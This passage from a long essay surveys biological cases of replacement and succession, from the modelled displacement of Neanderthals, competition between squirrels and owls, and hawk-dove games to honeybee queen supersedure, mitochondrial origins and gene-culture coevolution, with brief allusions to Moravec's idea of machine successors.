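In a hypothetical example, Europe has room for ten bands, all Neanderthal at first. In each step, one band, picked at random, dies out, and one of the nine surviving bands, each equally likely, sends a group to settle the empty territory. In one step out of ten, a band of modern humans from Africa also competes for the territory. It has no advantage over its nine rivals, so it wins one time in ten. The chance that a first modern band settles in any given step is therefore 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Kolodny and Feldman's equations give the following chances for each step.

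| Modern bands out of ten | Chance of one more | Chance of one fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0% |
| 1 | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| 5 | 28.0% | 27.5% |
| 9 | 10.0% | 9.9% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% |

Otherwise, the number of modern bands stays the same. With one to nine modern bands, gains and losses are almost equally likely, so the number drifts up and down at random. If all the modern bands die out, others will come from Africa, but there are no Neanderthals elsewhere to replace the last Neanderthal bands. Given enough time, the number of modern bands is therefore certain to reach ten and stay there.

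Most attempts fail. If no more modern bands arrive, the descendants of one that has just settled have a one in ten chance of eventually filling all ten territories, the same chance as any other band's. If each attempt ends before the next begins, the Neanderthals have a 90% chance of surviving the first, a 35% chance of surviving ten, and a 0.5% chance of surviving fifty. A successful takeover lasts 81 steps on average, so each territory changes hands about eight times. If each territory changes hands once every 500 years, the takeover lasts about 4,000 years.

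Kolodny and Feldman simulated a Europe with up to 500 bands to test whether neutral replacement, in which neither species has an advantage, would take too long to fit the evidence. Assuming 12,000 years of coexistence and 5,000 people in bands of 50, they would reject the neutral model only if each territory changed hands less than about once in 500 years. Scaling their result to a 5,000-year overlap raises that limit to about once in 200 years. Nobody knows how often Neanderthal bands died out or lost their land.

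The result holds even if Neanderthals sometimes entered Africa. If bands of both species were equally likely to migrate, the species with twice the population would be nearly four times as likely to replace the other. It would send out more migrants, and each migrant would have a better chance of taking over the smaller population. In small populations, chance can also outweigh a modest advantage, so Neanderthals might have been replaced even if they had been slightly better adapted.

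This would still be competitive displacement, because the newcomers take territory that Neanderthals would otherwise have kept. But it would not be an example of Moravec's rule, since the winner is not superior. In the competition equations, the two species would have equal carrying capacities and both coefficients would be 1. Neither species then has an advantage, and chance decides the outcome.

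The model's main weakness is that it assumes a steady supply of migrants without explaining it. If modern humans were numerous because they were better at finding food, the model omits the advantage that mattered. But they might also have been numerous because Africa could support more people, even if they were no more able than Neanderthals. Kolodny and Feldman present the model as a null hypothesis, a simple explanation that evidence must rule out before anyone needs a more elaborate one. They think it highly likely that some differences between the two species affected survival, and they did not show that the species were equal.

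They also propose a test. If modern humans had become a substantial part of Europe's population and then declined sharply, that would count against their having a strong advantage over Neanderthals. The Ranis people did disappear, but they had only a few hundred breeding individuals, too few to meet this test. Small groups often die out by chance even when they have an advantage. The evidence so far can be explained without an overwhelming advantage, but it doesn't show whether modern humans had a slight advantage or none.

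### Defence, violence and retreat

Very little evidence shows how individual Neanderthals responded to the newcomers. A Neanderthal man from Shanidar Cave in Iraq had a partly healed rib wound, possibly from a thrown spear, but nobody knows who caused it. At Goyet in Belgium, marks on Neanderthal bones suggest that these individuals were butchered and eaten. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues could determine the sex of some of them, all women, adolescent girls or young boys, and found no close relatives in the group. Chemical traces in the bones suggest that they came from elsewhere. They may have been victims of a raid, but modern humans might not have reached Belgium by then, so the attackers could well have been other Neanderthals.

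Organised defence of a region would have required many bands to act together, and archaeologists have found no sign that they did. Neanderthals were also spread so thinly that, according to *Living on the edge*, fighting with modern humans could explain local losses but not why the whole population disappeared. Interbreeding doesn't show whether relations were friendly, because the DNA would look the same whether or not both parents were willing.

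There is equally little evidence that Neanderthals yielded peacefully. They began disappearing from the north-east of their range about 44,000 years ago, but the map would look the same whether bands retreated or died out where they were and nobody replaced them. Vaesen and colleagues point out that some living hunter-gatherers avoid competing with their neighbours. Neanderthals may have done so too, but a band that moved to avoid strangers would leave much the same traces as one that moved to follow game.

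## How living animals defend or give up their position

Biologists can record which living animals attack, which back off, and how the numbers of each species then change, whereas nobody recorded how Neanderthals responded to modern humans. Biologists who study behaviour usually call a species dominant if its members win most of their contests with another species. A species can lose nearly all of these contests and still outnumber its rival.

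### Killing between species

Carnivores often kill other carnivores. Palomares and Caro (1999), in *Interspecific Killing among Mammalian Carnivores*, found 97 pairs of killer and victim species in the published literature, with 27 species as killers and 54 as victims. They counted only witnessed killings and bodies that clearly showed what had killed them. They left out remains found in a carnivore's diet, because the carnivore might have found the animal already dead.

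Such killing can cause a large share of a species' deaths. Lions, hyenas and leopards accounted for 68% of the deaths of young cheetahs in Tanzania, and lions for 55% of the deaths of spotted hyenas in the Serengeti. A high share doesn't by itself mean that the species is declining. Size usually decides who kills whom. Solitary carnivores killed victims averaging about half their own weight, while carnivores that live in groups could kill animals up to 12 times their own weight. *Which Carnivores Kill Other Carnivores* (2006) also concluded that relative body size matters most, though sharing the same food makes attacks more likely.

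Hunger doesn't fully explain the killing. Of the 21 killer species for which Palomares and Caro had information, only 10 always ate at least part of the victim. *Interspecific killing of wolverines by one wolf pack* (Young, Saalfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes a pack in Alaska that killed three wolverines in 13 months and ate none of them. The wolves may have been defending food or territory. Killing a competitor can leave more food for the killer even if it doesn't eat the body.

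People had exterminated the wolves in Yellowstone National Park by the 1920s, and coyotes lived there without them for about 70 years. After wolves returned in 1995, coyote density fell by 39%. In neighbouring Grand Teton National Park, coyotes were 33% scarcer in places with many wolves than in places with few or none. Wolves killed few coyotes that held territories, but they caused five of the nine recorded deaths among wandering coyotes. Wanderers were also more than twice as likely to leave areas where wolves were common.

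*Yellowstone Wolves and the Forces That Structure Natural Systems* says only that coyote numbers may have declined because of the wolves. A comparison of one park before and after the wolves' return can't rule out the effects of other changes in those years, but the difference between places with and without wolves makes coincidence less likely. Coyotes still outnumbered wolves across the region. On Isle Royale, an island in Lake Superior, wolves eliminated coyotes, according to *Variable effects of wolves on niche breadth and density of intraguild competitors*. Mainland coyotes can move to land that wolves don't use, and others can arrive from elsewhere to replace those that die, but both are much harder on an island.

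Yellowstone's cougars also lose to wolves, which steal their kills and sometimes kill the cougars themselves. *Diets, dominance hierarchies, and kleptoparasitism drive asymmetrical interactions between wolves and cougars* attributes the cougars' survival to terrain where they can escape and to a shift in diet from elk toward deer. Deer are smaller, so a cougar finishes one sooner and wolves have less time to find it at the carcass.

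### Chimpanzees and gorillas at Loango

Attacks of this kind are not limited to carnivores. *Lethal coalitionary attacks of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) on gorillas* (Southern, Deschner and Pika, 2021) describes two in Loango National Park, Gabon. Between 2014 and 2018, the researchers had watched chimpanzees from one community meet gorillas nine times, always peacefully, and in two of those meetings the apes fed in the same trees.

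In February 2019, a party of 27 chimpanzees had just split up when 18 of them came upon five gorillas. The silverback, the adult male of the gorilla group, charged and knocked an adolescent female chimpanzee into the air. About nine male chimpanzees then surrounded him and repeatedly jumped on him and hit him. He retreated about 30 metres with the other gorillas, but an infant was left behind and died while the chimpanzees were holding it. In December, 27 chimpanzees found seven gorillas in a tree. The silverback climbed down and fled after about ten minutes. One mother pulled her infant back from a chimpanzee and escaped with it, but the chimpanzees took another mother's infant, and a female chimpanzee ate most of its body.

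The cause is unclear. Both attacks came when fruit was scarce and the two species were eating much the same food, which suggests competition. But the attacks also resembled chimpanzee raids on other chimpanzee communities, and both happened at the edge of the territory, during or just after a patrol. Hunting is less likely, since the chimpanzees were noisy long before the killings and mostly ignored the meat. Southern and colleagues acknowledge that their own presence may have frightened the gorillas, which were not used to people. The attacks show that a silverback, though much stronger than any single chimpanzee, may withdraw when he is outnumbered, but two attacks are too few to show whether chimpanzees reduce the number of gorillas at Loango.

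### When it pays to yield

Biologists use the hawk-dove game to work out when an animal should fight and when it should give up. In the version in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976), an animal can either escalate, fighting until its opponent retreats or one of them is injured, or display, making threats but retreating if the opponent escalates. Gains and losses are measured in offspring.

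Suppose an animal gains 2 points for winning the resource and loses 10 for being injured. If both animals escalate, each has an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 10, for an average of −4. If one escalates and the other displays, the first gets 2 and the second gets 0. If both display, each has an even chance of getting the resource, for an average of 1. The best choice therefore depends on how often other animals escalate.

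| How often opponents escalate | Average gain from escalating | Average gain from displaying |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 10% of the time | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 20% of the time | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 30% of the time | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Always | −4.0 | 0.0 |

Escalating does better than displaying when it is rare, so it spreads, but it does worse when it is common. The population settles where the two do equally well, which is when an animal's chance of escalating is 2/10, the value of the resource divided by the harm from an injury. Maynard Smith and Parker call this an evolutionarily stable strategy, because a rare individual that behaves differently can't do better once everyone else follows it. Both animals then escalate in only 4% of contests (0.2 × 0.2). In the other 96%, one gives up without a fight to the end.

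Yielding is therefore common, but it evolves because it benefits the animal that yields. If selection favoured whatever was best for the species, all of these animals would display and gain 1 on average, instead of 0.8. That wouldn't last, because a single animal that escalated would gain 2 each time. *Rapid environmental change in games* points out that a more valuable resource can leave all the animals worse off. If the resource were worth 9 instead of 2, animals would escalate 90% of the time and gain only 0.45 on average. If it were worth more than the loss from an injury, every animal would always escalate.

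In most real contests, one animal arrived first, and both can benefit from letting that settle the contest. Suppose every animal fights when it owns a territory and leaves when it is the intruder. If each is the owner half the time, it gains 2 as owner and 0 as intruder, for an average of 1. An animal that also fought as an intruder would average −1, because it would meet owners that fight back. One that displayed instead of fighting when it was the owner would average 0.5. "Owner fights, intruder leaves" is therefore stable, even if owners are no stronger than intruders and have no more to lose.

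By the same arithmetic, the opposite rule is also stable. If all owners leave and all intruders fight, an owner that stays to fight does worse than one that leaves. Yet this rule is almost nonexistent in nature, according to *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information*. Maynard Smith's best-known example of it, mentioned in the University of Helsinki's *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (2011), is a group-living spider. By contrast, Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, list animals from sea urchins to mammals in which the first to arrive tends to win.

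Biologists disagree about why owners usually win. Owners may be better fighters, which is how they got their territories, or they may have more to lose because they know the ground. Kokko and colleagues show that respect for owners can evolve without either advantage. In their model, animals without a territory can fight for one or wait for an owner to die. The benefit of waiting depends on how many others are waiting and how often owners die, and both depend on how much fighting there is. A population that begins with everyone fighting may stay that way, but otherwise it usually evolves at least partial respect for owners rather than a rule that owners give way to intruders. Their review of experiments found no clear answer about real animals, partly because the experiments often couldn't separate an animal's willingness to fight from its ability to win.

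### Contests between two species

The result of the hawk-dove game changes when the rivals belong to two species instead of one. Within one species, fighters meet more fighters as fighting spreads, which limits fighting. When two species compete, each animal's opponents come from a separate population. With the payoffs above, if one species escalates more than 20% of the time, members of the other do better by yielding. The more often they yield, the more the first species gains by escalating. The standard result, as Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2021) explain in *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games*, is that one population ends up always fighting and the other always yielding, from almost any starting point. In their own model, however, which was written for cases such as buyers and sellers of houses, both populations can keep mixing the two choices if some individuals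 judge their opponents from only a few encounters.

When closely related bird species fight, the same species usually wins. *The outcomes of most aggressive interactions among closely related bird species are asymmetric* (Martin, Freshwater and Ghalambor, 2017) covers 26,212 contests between 270 pairs of species, such as vultures at carcasses and hummingbirds at flowers. In 80% of the pairs, one species won at least 80% of the contests. Of the 28 pairs recorded in more than one place, 26 had the same species winning most contests everywhere.

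The game is not the only explanation, because members of different species also differ in strength. *When David Beats Goliath* reports that the larger species won most contests in 201 of 246 pairs of bird species, and the smaller in 43. A small bird that yields to a larger one may be avoiding a fight it would lose. Martin and colleagues point out that the losing species can often live on food or in places too poor for the winner. This corresponds to partial overlap in the competition equations.

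### Grey squirrels, red squirrels and pine martens

Landowners began releasing North American grey squirrels in Britain in the 1870s, and greys have since replaced the native red squirrels in most of England and Wales. The two species seldom fight, but they compete for food. Greys digest acorns better, reach higher densities in broadleaved woods and take seeds that reds have buried, so fewer young reds survive.

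Greys also carry squirrelpox, a virus that rarely harms them but kills most of the reds that catch it. Steven Rushton of Newcastle University and his colleagues estimated in 2006 that reds declined 17 to 25 times faster where greys carried the virus. Greys have also replaced reds in parts of northern Italy, where researchers have not found squirrelpox. Competition alone can therefore apparently displace reds, though infection made their replacement in Britain much faster.

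The replacement can also be reversed. Pine martens, tree-climbing relatives of the weasel, had nearly disappeared from Britain and Ireland because people trapped them and cleared the woods. As martens recovered in Ireland and Scotland, grey squirrels declined and reds returned. Martens eat both species, but reds evolved alongside them and are warier. In feeding experiments in Northern Ireland, red squirrels avoided feeders that smelled of marten, while greys did not. Grey squirrels are the better competitors in woods without martens, but they may lose that advantage where martens are present. Greys still have a refuge in towns, where martens are scarce.

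### Barred owls and northern spotted owls

The northern spotted owl lives in old forests from British Columbia to northern California. Logging had already reduced its numbers when the US government listed it as threatened in 1990. By then it also faced a rival from eastern North America, the barred owl, which had spread west during the twentieth century, perhaps helped by the trees that settlers planted on the Great Plains. Barred owls are larger and more aggressive, eat a wider range of prey and need less land per pair, so many more of them can live in the same forest.

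Spotted owls often yield to barred owls. They call less when barred owls are nearby, which may spare them an attack but also makes it harder to find a mate or hold a territory. To test whether barred owls were causing the decline in spotted owls, David Wiens of the US Geological Survey and his colleagues removed barred owls from parts of five study areas and left them alone in other parts. In results published in 2021, spotted owls declined by 12.1% a year where barred owls remained and by 0.2% a year where the team had removed them. This is much stronger evidence of competitive displacement than fossils can provide, because the researchers changed the number of rivals and kept comparable areas as controls. The experiment doesn't rule out logging as a contributing cause, since the loss of old forest leaves the two species less room to live apart.

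In August 2024, the US Fish and Wildlife Service approved a plan for trained shooters to kill up to about 450,000 barred owls over 30 years in Washington, Oregon and California. Animal-welfare groups sued to stop it, and some opponents argue that more barred owls will move in to replace those that are shot. In October 2025, the Senate rejected a resolution to overturn the plan by 72 votes to 25. If the shooting works, spotted owls will keep part of their range because people killed their rivals, while individual spotted owls continue to avoid the larger barred owls.

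### How often introduced competitors cause extinction

Red squirrels and spotted owls have lost much of their ranges, but neither species is extinct. People have moved thousands of species to new places, and these introductions are a broader test than cases chosen because a native species was in trouble. The American ecologist Mark Davis concluded in a 2003 review that competition from introduced species rarely drives natives extinct, and that predators, disease and habitat loss are much more dangerous. On Guam, the introduced brown tree snake wiped out most of the native forest birds by eating them. In Hawaii, introduced mosquitoes spread malaria among native birds that had little resistance to it.

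Plants are a useful comparison because they compete for light, water and soil but don't hunt one another. Dov Sax and Steven Gaines reported in 2008 that New Zealand had about 2,065 native plant species and 2,069 introduced ones growing wild. Only three of the natives had died out, about one in 700. Many of the newcomers were probably not better competitors than any native, so this ratio is not quite the one needed to test Moravec's "almost never". But if superior rivals nearly always eliminated the species they met, about 2,000 new plants should have caused more than three extinctions, provided they had been there long enough.

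Most of the introduced plants arrived within the past two centuries, and some native trees live longer than that. A population can survive for generations after its seedlings have stopped growing to maturity, so some extinctions may already be inevitable but not yet visible. Sax and Gaines took this possibility seriously. The fossil evidence from the sea floor covers much longer periods, and competitive exclusion seems to be rare there too.

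Global counts also leave out local losses. Arctic foxes survive across the far north, but Palomares and Caro report that red foxes can eliminate them from islands and the edges of their range.

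## Successors that arise inside colonies, cells and lineages

Most of the newcomers described so far, from grey squirrels to modern humans, came from somewhere else, but some successors arise inside the group they replace. Worker honeybees rear the queen that takes over from their mother, and some spiders die feeding their young. An engineered successor is one that its maker intended and designed, that is more capable than its maker, and that replaces it. If nature has one, it is most likely to be among cases like these.

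### How honeybees replace a failing queen

A honeybee colony normally has one queen and tens of thousands of workers, nearly all of them her daughters. The workers seldom lay eggs, but in late spring a healthy queen lays about 850 to 3,200 a day. When her laying declines, the workers rear a new queen while the old one is still alive, a process beekeepers call supersedure.

Any fertilised egg can become a worker or a queen, depending on the larva's diet. Workers secrete a rich food called royal jelly from glands in their heads and feed it to future queens throughout larval life. Future workers get a plainer diet after the first few days.

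Honey bee workers choose which larva becomes queen mainly when the queen dies suddenly and they must turn young worker larvae into queens. When a colony is about to split, according to *Cryptic “royal” subfamilies in honey bee (Apis mellifera) colonies*, the queen lays eggs in special cups and then leaves with about three-quarters of the workers before the new queens emerge. In supersedure, the failing queen presumably also lays the egg for her replacement in one of these cups.

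*Honey bees consider larval nutritional status rather than genetic relatedness* (Sagili, Metz and colleagues, 2018) tested how workers choose larvae to raise as emergency queens. The team withheld food from some one-day-old larvae for four hours, then let workers choose between hungry and well-fed ones. Workers responded to nutrition rather than kinship. *Strength surpasses relatedness* likewise found that workers did not prefer their closest relatives. Some fathers' daughters still become emergency queens more often than expected from their numbers, perhaps because all workers find those larvae more attractive.

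Workers must detect that a queen is failing before they can replace her. McAfee, Chapman and colleagues (2025) traced one possible signal in *Elevated virus infection of honey bee queens reduces methyl oleate production*. They injected 27 caged queens with live virus, inactivated virus or salt water, and measured seven compounds in the queens' scent. Only methyl oleate was clearly scarcer in queens with more virus. It was also scarcer in uninfected queens whose ovaries had shrunk because a cage kept them from laying freely. Workers therefore probably respond to the state of the queen's ovaries, not to the infection itself.

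The team then gave ten queenless colonies nothing, ten a commercial mixture of queen scents, and ten the same mixture with methyl oleate added. After 52 hours, the colonies given methyl oleate had fewer cells for rearing queens than the colonies given nothing. The mixture alone had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. McAfee and colleagues call this a candidate mechanism. The evidence is limited because the dose for each day of the trial was about ten times what one queen carries, the team did not test methyl oleate by itself, and no compound was clearly linked to the amount of virus among queens living in ordinary colonies.

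Workers may also notice poor egg-laying directly. Unfertilised eggs become males, so males in cells meant for workers show that the queen is failing to fertilise her eggs. *Sperm use economy of honeybee (Apis mellifera) queens* points out that an ageing queen could delay her replacement by using more sperm on each egg, which would hide the decline. Workers can also kill the old queen.

### When replacement pays

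Workers seldom breed, so they pass on their genes mainly through the queen's offspring. Biologists weigh such gains by relatedness, roughly the chance that two animals share a gene through recent common descent. A queen mates with about 12 males on average, but ten makes the arithmetic easier. A male bee has only one set of chromosomes, so all his daughters inherit identical genes from him. Workers with the same father are therefore related by 0.75, and workers with different fathers by 0.25. If ten fathers contribute equally, a worker shares her father with one in ten of the old queen's daughters, and her average relatedness to them is

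0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.30

The new queen is one of those daughters. She passes half her genes to each of her own daughters, so the worker's relatedness to them is 0.15. If we count only daughters, workers benefit from replacing the old queen once a new one would produce more than twice as many. If a young queen could lay 2,000 eggs a day, they would benefit once the old queen laid fewer than 1,000.

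The number of fathers does not affect this threshold, because it changes both figures in proportion, but the risk that replacement kills the colony does. McAfee and colleagues cite a finding that colonies going through a change or loss of queen were 3.1 times as likely to die in the next 50 days, though some of them were probably weak already. If one replacement in five killed the colony, the new queen would have to produce 2.5 times as many daughters. Losing a healthy queen would do even more harm. Peters (1999), in *Mate number kin selection and social conflicts*, uses the danger that a daughter will attack her mother to explain why honeybees, unlike stingless bees, do not usually keep virgin queens in the nest.

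The old queen has the same threshold, because she is related by 0.5 to her daughters and by 0.25 to her granddaughters. She too leaves more copies of her genes if a daughter more than twice as productive takes over, which may be why she lays the egg for her own replacement. Sons create a small conflict, because for them the workers' threshold is about 1.7 while the queen's is still two. The workers therefore start to benefit from her replacement slightly before she does.

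Supersedure meets some of the four conditions. The new queen lays more eggs than the old one and takes her place. Royal jelly resembles design, since it turns a larva into a queen instead of a worker. But the workers don't choose her genes, and they show no sign of intending anything. In McAfee's experiment, queenless colonies built fewer queen cells when given plastic strips with the right scent. Bees that understood what they were replacing should have built more. The workers that raise the new queen also keep their own roles, and she belongs to the same species as they do.

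### Parents that die for their young

In several species of velvet spider, the mother regurgitates food for her spiderlings and they then eat her. The British biologist William Hamilton explained in 1964 how such behaviour can evolve. In its usual form, Hamilton's rule states that selection favours a costly act toward a relative when

r·b > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring its relative has as a result, and r is the relatedness of the two animals. An animal related to its sister by 0.5 should give up one offspring only if the sister gains more than two.

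When young eat their mother, it is simpler to count surviving offspring, because she is equally related to those she saves and those she will never have. Suppose a spider that escaped would have a one-in-ten chance of raising another 30 young. By being eaten, she gives up three on average, so natural selection favors the sacrifice if it lets more than three extra spiderlings survive. A young spider that could expect several more broods would lose more offspring than she gained by the same sacrifice. *In the Light of Evolution* (2007) applies the same reasoning to worker insects, which help most readily when their relatives gain more than the workers lose by not breeding.

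Spiders do not work this out. Hamilton wrote only that an animal "will seem to value" its neighbours' reproduction according to relatedness, in a passage quoted in University of Sussex lecture slides.

It is less clear whether the tiny worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* sacrifices itself for its young. When food runs low, it stops laying its eggs, and the larvae hatch inside it and devour it. *Does senescence promote fitness in Caenorhabditis elegans by causing death?* describes how the meal may help the larvae reach a tough form that can travel to new food. The parent's skin lasts for some time after its death and keeps other animals away from the remains. The parent's death looks like an adaptation for feeding the young, but biologists have not settled whether it is one or just the result of a failure to lay eggs under stress. Either way, the young of spiders and worms grow up no more capable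 than their parents were, so this is ordinary reproduction except that the parent dies early.

### Did genes once replace an earlier genetic material?

Today's genetic material may have had a predecessor. Graham Cairns-Smith, a chemist at the University of Glasgow, began to develop this idea in the mid-1960s and called it genetic takeover (Moravec later applied it to machines). Cairns-Smith proposed that the first things to evolve were clay crystals. A crystal grows by repeating its pattern, including any defects, and if it breaks, the pieces keep growing with the same defects. Defects that helped a crystal grow or spread would have become more common, much as useful genes do.

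Some clays might then have helped form organic molecules that helped the clay grow. Eventually one kind of organic molecule, RNA or something like it, became able to copy itself. It evolved faster than the crystals could, and life no longer needed the clay. Cairns-Smith compared the clay to the scaffolding under a stone arch, which builders take away once the arch can stand.

If this happened, a genetic material helped to build its own replacement and then lost its role completely. But it is a conjecture, and the only direct test was discouraging. In 2007, the chemist Bart Kahr and his colleagues split crystals of an organic salt and grew new crystals from the pieces. The new crystals inherited their parents' defects but also acquired so many others that the inherited pattern could not have lasted.

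The RNA world hypothesis, in which RNA carried inheritance before DNA did, has much better support. RNA can store information as DNA does, and some RNA molecules also speed up chemical reactions, though proteins do most of this in modern cells. Cells still make the building blocks of DNA by altering those of RNA, and RNA still carries out the central step in assembling proteins. Both processes look like remnants of an older system. DNA is chemically more stable, which would explain why it took over long-term storage.

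The chemist Robert Shapiro objected that RNA is too complicated to have formed by chance, and proposed that life began with simpler networks of reactions. His objection concerns where RNA came from, so RNA could still have come before DNA. Direct evidence is out of reach, because the oldest DNA yet recovered is about two million years old and life began more than three billion years earlier. Even if the hypothesis is right, DNA replaced RNA in only one role, since every living cell still depends on RNA. Molecules can't intend or design anything, so neither takeover could meet more than two of the four conditions.

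### The bacteria that became mitochondria

In a third change of this kind, which is well established, free-living bacteria evolved into mitochondria, the structures in which most complex cells extract energy from food. Their ancestor began living inside another cell more than 1.8 billion years ago. Mitochondria and chloroplasts, the green structures in plant cells that have a similar history, now have fewer than 5% of the genes of their free-living relatives, according to *The economics of organellar gene loss and endosymbiotic gene transfer*. Some of the missing genes disappeared, and others moved into the DNA of the cell's nucleus.

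A human mitochondrion contains more than a thousand kinds of protein, but it still makes only 13 of them from its own genes, according to *Mitonuclear Interactions in the Maintenance of Mitochondrial Integrity*. The cell makes the rest from genes in the nucleus and moves them into the mitochondrion. *Mitochondrial genomes revisited* estimates the number of genes in the last common ancestor of all complex cells, and *Ribosomal protein L10 is encoded in the mitochondrial genome* gives counts for several living groups. The bacterium at the top of the table, from *A Census of Nuclear Cyanobacterial Recruits in the Plant Kingdom*, is a modern counterpart of the one that originally came to live inside another cell.

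| Genome | Genes for proteins |
|---|---|
| The bacterium *Mesorhizobium loti* | more than 6,700 |
| Mitochondria of the last common ancestor (estimate) | at least 69 |
| Mitochondria of *Reclinomonas americana*, a single-celled organism | 67 |
| Mitochondria of land plants and their closest algal relatives | about 30 to 40 |
| Human mitochondria | 13 |
| Mitochondria of the malaria parasite | 3 |

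The largest drop in the table comes before the last common ancestor, so most of the genes had gone by then. *MitoCOGs* also reports that most of the transfers happened early.

A gene moves from the mitochondrion to the nucleus in three stages. First, a piece of mitochondrial DNA enters the nucleus. The copy must then work there, and the cell needs a way to deliver its protein to the mitochondrion. After that, the original gene can decay without harm. *The Roles of Mitochondrion in Intergenomic Gene Transfer in Plants* describes how biologists have reproduced the beginning of this process. They put a marker gene that works only in the nucleus into mitochondrial DNA, then looked for cells in which it had switched on.

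Genes move mostly from the mitochondria to the nucleus, probably because a cell has many mitochondria and only one nucleus, so it can survive when a mitochondrion bursts and spills its DNA. It is less certain why any genes stay behind. *MitoCOGs* notes that the genes found in every mitochondrial genome all make parts of the machinery for extracting energy, and suggests that a mitochondrion may need to adjust those parts on the spot. Some mitochondria have lost all their genes.

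The ancestral bacterium's descendants can no longer live outside a cell, but by number they are among the most successful bacteria that ever lived, with hundreds or thousands in a typical human cell. The bacterium merged with an existing host cell rather than building a successor, and the two lineages became an organism that neither could have become alone.

### Organisms that prepare the ground for others

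An organism can also help its successors by changing its surroundings. Cyanobacteria are microbes that live by photosynthesis and release oxygen as waste. Chemical changes in rocks from about 2.4 billion years ago are good evidence that oxygen began to build up in the air at that time. Oxygen is poisonous to many microbes that evolved without it, and some scientists think it caused a mass extinction, but microbes leave so few recognisable fossils that nobody can count the losses. Many microbes that cannot tolerate oxygen still live in mud and in animals' guts.

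Oxygen from cyanobacteria later made large, active animals possible, but nothing replaced the cyanobacteria. They are still abundant in the sea, and chloroplasts descend from them.

Plants that colonise bare ground sometimes lose it to the plants they help. Ecologists call the series of species that occupy a place after a disturbance has cleared it succession. For much of the twentieth century, they followed the American botanist Frederic Clements, who held that each set of plants makes the site fit for the next. Connell and Slatyer (1977), in *Mechanisms of Succession in Natural Communities and Their Role in Community Stability*, called this facilitation and set out two alternatives. Under tolerance, the later species don't need help. They grow more slowly but can manage with less light or food, so they come up through the early plants and eventually shade them out. Under inhibition, which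 is an incumbency effect, the early plants keep the others out until they are killed, for example by a storm or a grazing animal. Long-lived species gradually accumulate because they give up their places less often.

Connell and Slatyer found the best evidence for facilitation in harsh places. On ground newly exposed by a retreating Alaskan glacier, the first plants make the soil less alkaline and add nitrogen and organic matter, and spruce seedlings seldom appear before then. On lake shores, pioneer plants stabilize the dune sand. Desert experiments showed that young saguaro cacti survive only in the shade of other plants or, occasionally, rocks. But Connell and Slatyer knew of no evidence for facilitation in the later stages of succession on land, and very little from the sea floor. They found no convincing example of tolerance. Later critics objected that real successions often mix several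 mechanisms, so the three models can't be treated as rival hypotheses.

Where facilitation does happen, the pioneers contribute to their own local disappearance. Alder, a common pioneer near Alaskan glaciers, has bacteria in its roots that take nitrogen from the air. The nitrogen feeds the alder and, as a by-product, enriches the soil, which helps spruce grow. By the time spruce shades out an alder thicket, the alders have scattered seed for years, and some of it lands on newly bare ground, so the species persists. Spruce would exist whether or not alder had ever grown there.

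### Did tools turn their users into a new species?

Clarke's precedent for a machine successor is different, because his ape-men did make things on purpose. In the chapter that Arsov transcribes, an ape-like ancestor began to use sticks and stones about a million years ago. Tools gave an advantage to individuals with more skilful fingers and to those that stood upright, which freed their hands. Sharp stones could do the work of large canine teeth, so the teeth shrank. Over many generations the tool users became *Homo sapiens*, and the older forms died out. Clarke supported this account with the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn's view that the simplest tools had set off the whole course of human evolution. In *Tomorrow’s Explorers* (2003), Clarke added machines and shortened the story to "tools invented man, who invented new tools, which replaced him".

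Biologists now call the general process gene-culture coevolution. A learned habit changes which genes are useful, and the genetic change may then affect the habit. The best-studied example is milk digestion. Most adults in the world digest milk sugar poorly, as other adult mammals do. But several peoples with a long history of dairying carry gene variants that keep the necessary enzyme active for life. Different mutations do this in Europe, East Africa and the Middle East, so the link between dairying and these variants is unlikely to be a coincidence.

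Even here, the habit was only part of the cause. In 2022, Richard Evershed of the University of Bristol and his colleagues reported that Europeans had used milk for thousands of years before the variant became common. They suggested that it spread mainly during famines and epidemics, when diarrhoea from undigested milk could kill. People with and without the variant still belong to the same species.

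Clarke's claim is much larger, and the dates fit only part of it. Footprints at Laetoli in Tanzania show that human ancestors or their close relatives walked upright about 3.7 million years ago. The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi in Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old. Canine teeth had shrunk more than a million years before those tools were made. So the known stone tools came too late to explain either upright walking or smaller canines. Clarke could answer that sticks and unshaped stones came first. Chimpanzees use both, and neither would leave much trace. That may be true, but this part of the argument would then have no evidence to support it.

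The argument that tools shaped human evolution is stronger for brains and hands. Much of the growth in brain size came after stone tools appeared, and a precise grip would have helped anyone who made them. Cutting up meat, and later cooking it, also reduced the need for big back teeth. But it is hard to separate the effects of tools from those of everything else that was changing, including the climate, diet and the size of social groups.

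Tools didn't protect every group that lived near them. At Nyayanga in Kenya, archaeologists found stone tools at least 2.6 million years old alongside teeth of *Paranthropus*, a branch of the human family that later died out. It isn't certain that *Paranthropus* made the tools. If it did, the invention that Clarke credits with producing humans had no such effect on another group of toolmakers.

In the line that led to humans, descendants were more capable than their ancestors by almost any measure of skill with tools, and they eventually took their ancestors' place. This happened through gradual descent, so no single generation marked the change from one species to another, and the toolmakers did not intend it.

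### Why natural selection cannot plan ahead

Selection depends on the offspring that individuals actually leave, so an advantage in the distant future can't keep a gene in the population until then. Suppose half the population carries a gene that lowers its carriers' reproduction by 1% per generation but would make a far superior descendant possible after 1,000 generations. By then, only about one individual in 23,000 would still carry it, and in a population of 10,000 it would almost certainly have vanished. The same limit may have kept mammals small while the large dinosaurs lived. However, a step that reduces reproduction only very slightly can still spread by chance.

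Bees and spiders seem to prepare for the future because their ancestors faced the same events many times. Queens failed in countless earlier colonies, and the colonies that replaced their queens in time left more daughter colonies, which inherited the behavior. This process could not prepare a lineage for an event that happens once, such as the replacement of RNA by DNA.

Individual animals can plan a little. Western scrub jays store food in places where they have learned they will get no breakfast. This ability presumably evolved because it helped individual jays during their own lifetimes. As far as anyone knows, only humans can picture a descendant many generations away and work toward it, and even they bred animals for thousands of years before they could edit a gene.

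## Organisms that people have engineered to replace others

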